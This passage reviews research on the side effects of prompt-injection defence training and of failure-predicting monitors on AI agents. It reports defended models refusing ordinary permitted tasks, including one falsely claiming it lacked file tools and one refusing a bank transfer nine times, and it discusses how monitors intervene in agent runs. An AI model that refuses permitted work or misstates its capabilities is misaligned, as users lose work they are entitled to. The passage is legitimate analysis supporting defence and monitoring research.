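A safeguard can also cause lost work without raising an alarm, if the training behind it damages the model. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested three defences against prompt injection: StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. Like rerouting, all three change the model's weights instead of adding a monitor beside the agent, but they train the model's outputs rather than its activations. StruQ puts markers around instructions and data and trains the model to tell them apart. SecAlign trains it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and Meta SecAlign adds a separate message type for untrusted text.

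Li and Zhao gave each model 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, with at most ten steps per task. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the software had a 30% chance of adding an attack-like phrase to each tool result. If the model refused or wrote an invalid call, the software prompted it to try again.

| Model and defence | First step refused or invalid | Tasks completed | Step limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
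| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The failures in the first column happened before the model had seen any tool result, so the added phrases can't explain them. In one case, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The SecAlign version of Llama replied that it had no access to files, although its instructions listed the file tools, and kept saying so until it ran out of steps. In another, the SecAlign version of Mistral checked a bank balance correctly and then refused nine times in a row to make the requested transfer.

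Agents sometimes recovered from a failed first step by retrying. The StruQ version of Llama failed at the first step in three quarters of the tasks, but its completion rate was only six percentage points below the undefended model's. The StruQ version of Mistral rarely recovered, though a test of only the first step would have rated the two about equally because they failed there about as often.

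The completion figures may be too high for every model. Li and Zhao define completion as a correct result, but the last two columns always add up to 100%, so no tasks are recorded as finished incorrectly. They may have counted every run that finished, whether or not the result was correct.

Li and Zhao also tested 61 harmless technical passages that contained words such as "bypass" or "override". The StruQ version of Llama refused 70.5% of them and the SecAlign version 24.6%, while the undefended model refused none. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Li and Zhao picked passages that defended models refused and undefended models accepted. The results still show that security topics set off refusals, as the SecAlign version refused 45.2% of the passages about security but only 3.3% of the others.

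The paper's evidence is narrower than its subtitle, which says that defence training "breaks" agents. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, and Meta SecAlign did almost no damage. A monitor outside the model avoids this damage, but Anand and colleagues found that it can cause the same loop if it blocks calls without suggesting an alternative.

### Why a correct warning may not help

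Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that better detection may not be enough to reduce lost work. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict during a run whether the agent would fail its task. It predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it gave a probability of failure above 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Each run had at most 15 actions and three interventions.

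The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares the best of these four versions with the agent alone.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
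| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues separate two effects. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

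change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a 50-task trial with Qwen on ALFWorld, the agent failed about 89% of tasks without intervention (p), and intervening rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and broke about 56% of successful ones (d). The gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points, and the break-even failure rate is 82%. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points. The critic's accuracy affects the gain only through r and d, which also depend on how well the agent uses corrections. That ability varied widely, and MiniMax recovered after only 12% of interventions.

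A perfect critic, which would have triggered interventions only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. The real critic's timing was also not much better than chance. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded in 51.0% of tasks with the critic and 49.0% when the software intervened equally often at random. All the observed losses on this benchmark came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After such an interruption, the agent often dropped a correct answer and started searching needlessly, which could trigger the critic again.

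The critic predicted failed tasks, not harmful actions, so the formula covers only part of a safety monitor's purpose. Blocking a password leak is worthwhile even if the agent never finishes the task. But d matters for any monitor, and an operator can measure it in advance by running the same harmless tasks with and without the monitor. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a trial of 50 to 100 tasks.

Their other advice suits safety monitors less well. They recommend not intervening in the first two steps, but an agent can make a harmful call at step 1. Where interruptions do more harm than good, they suggest letting the agent finish several attempts and then choosing the best one. This works for answering questions or for tasks in an isolated workspace, but not when the attempts send real emails or delete real files.
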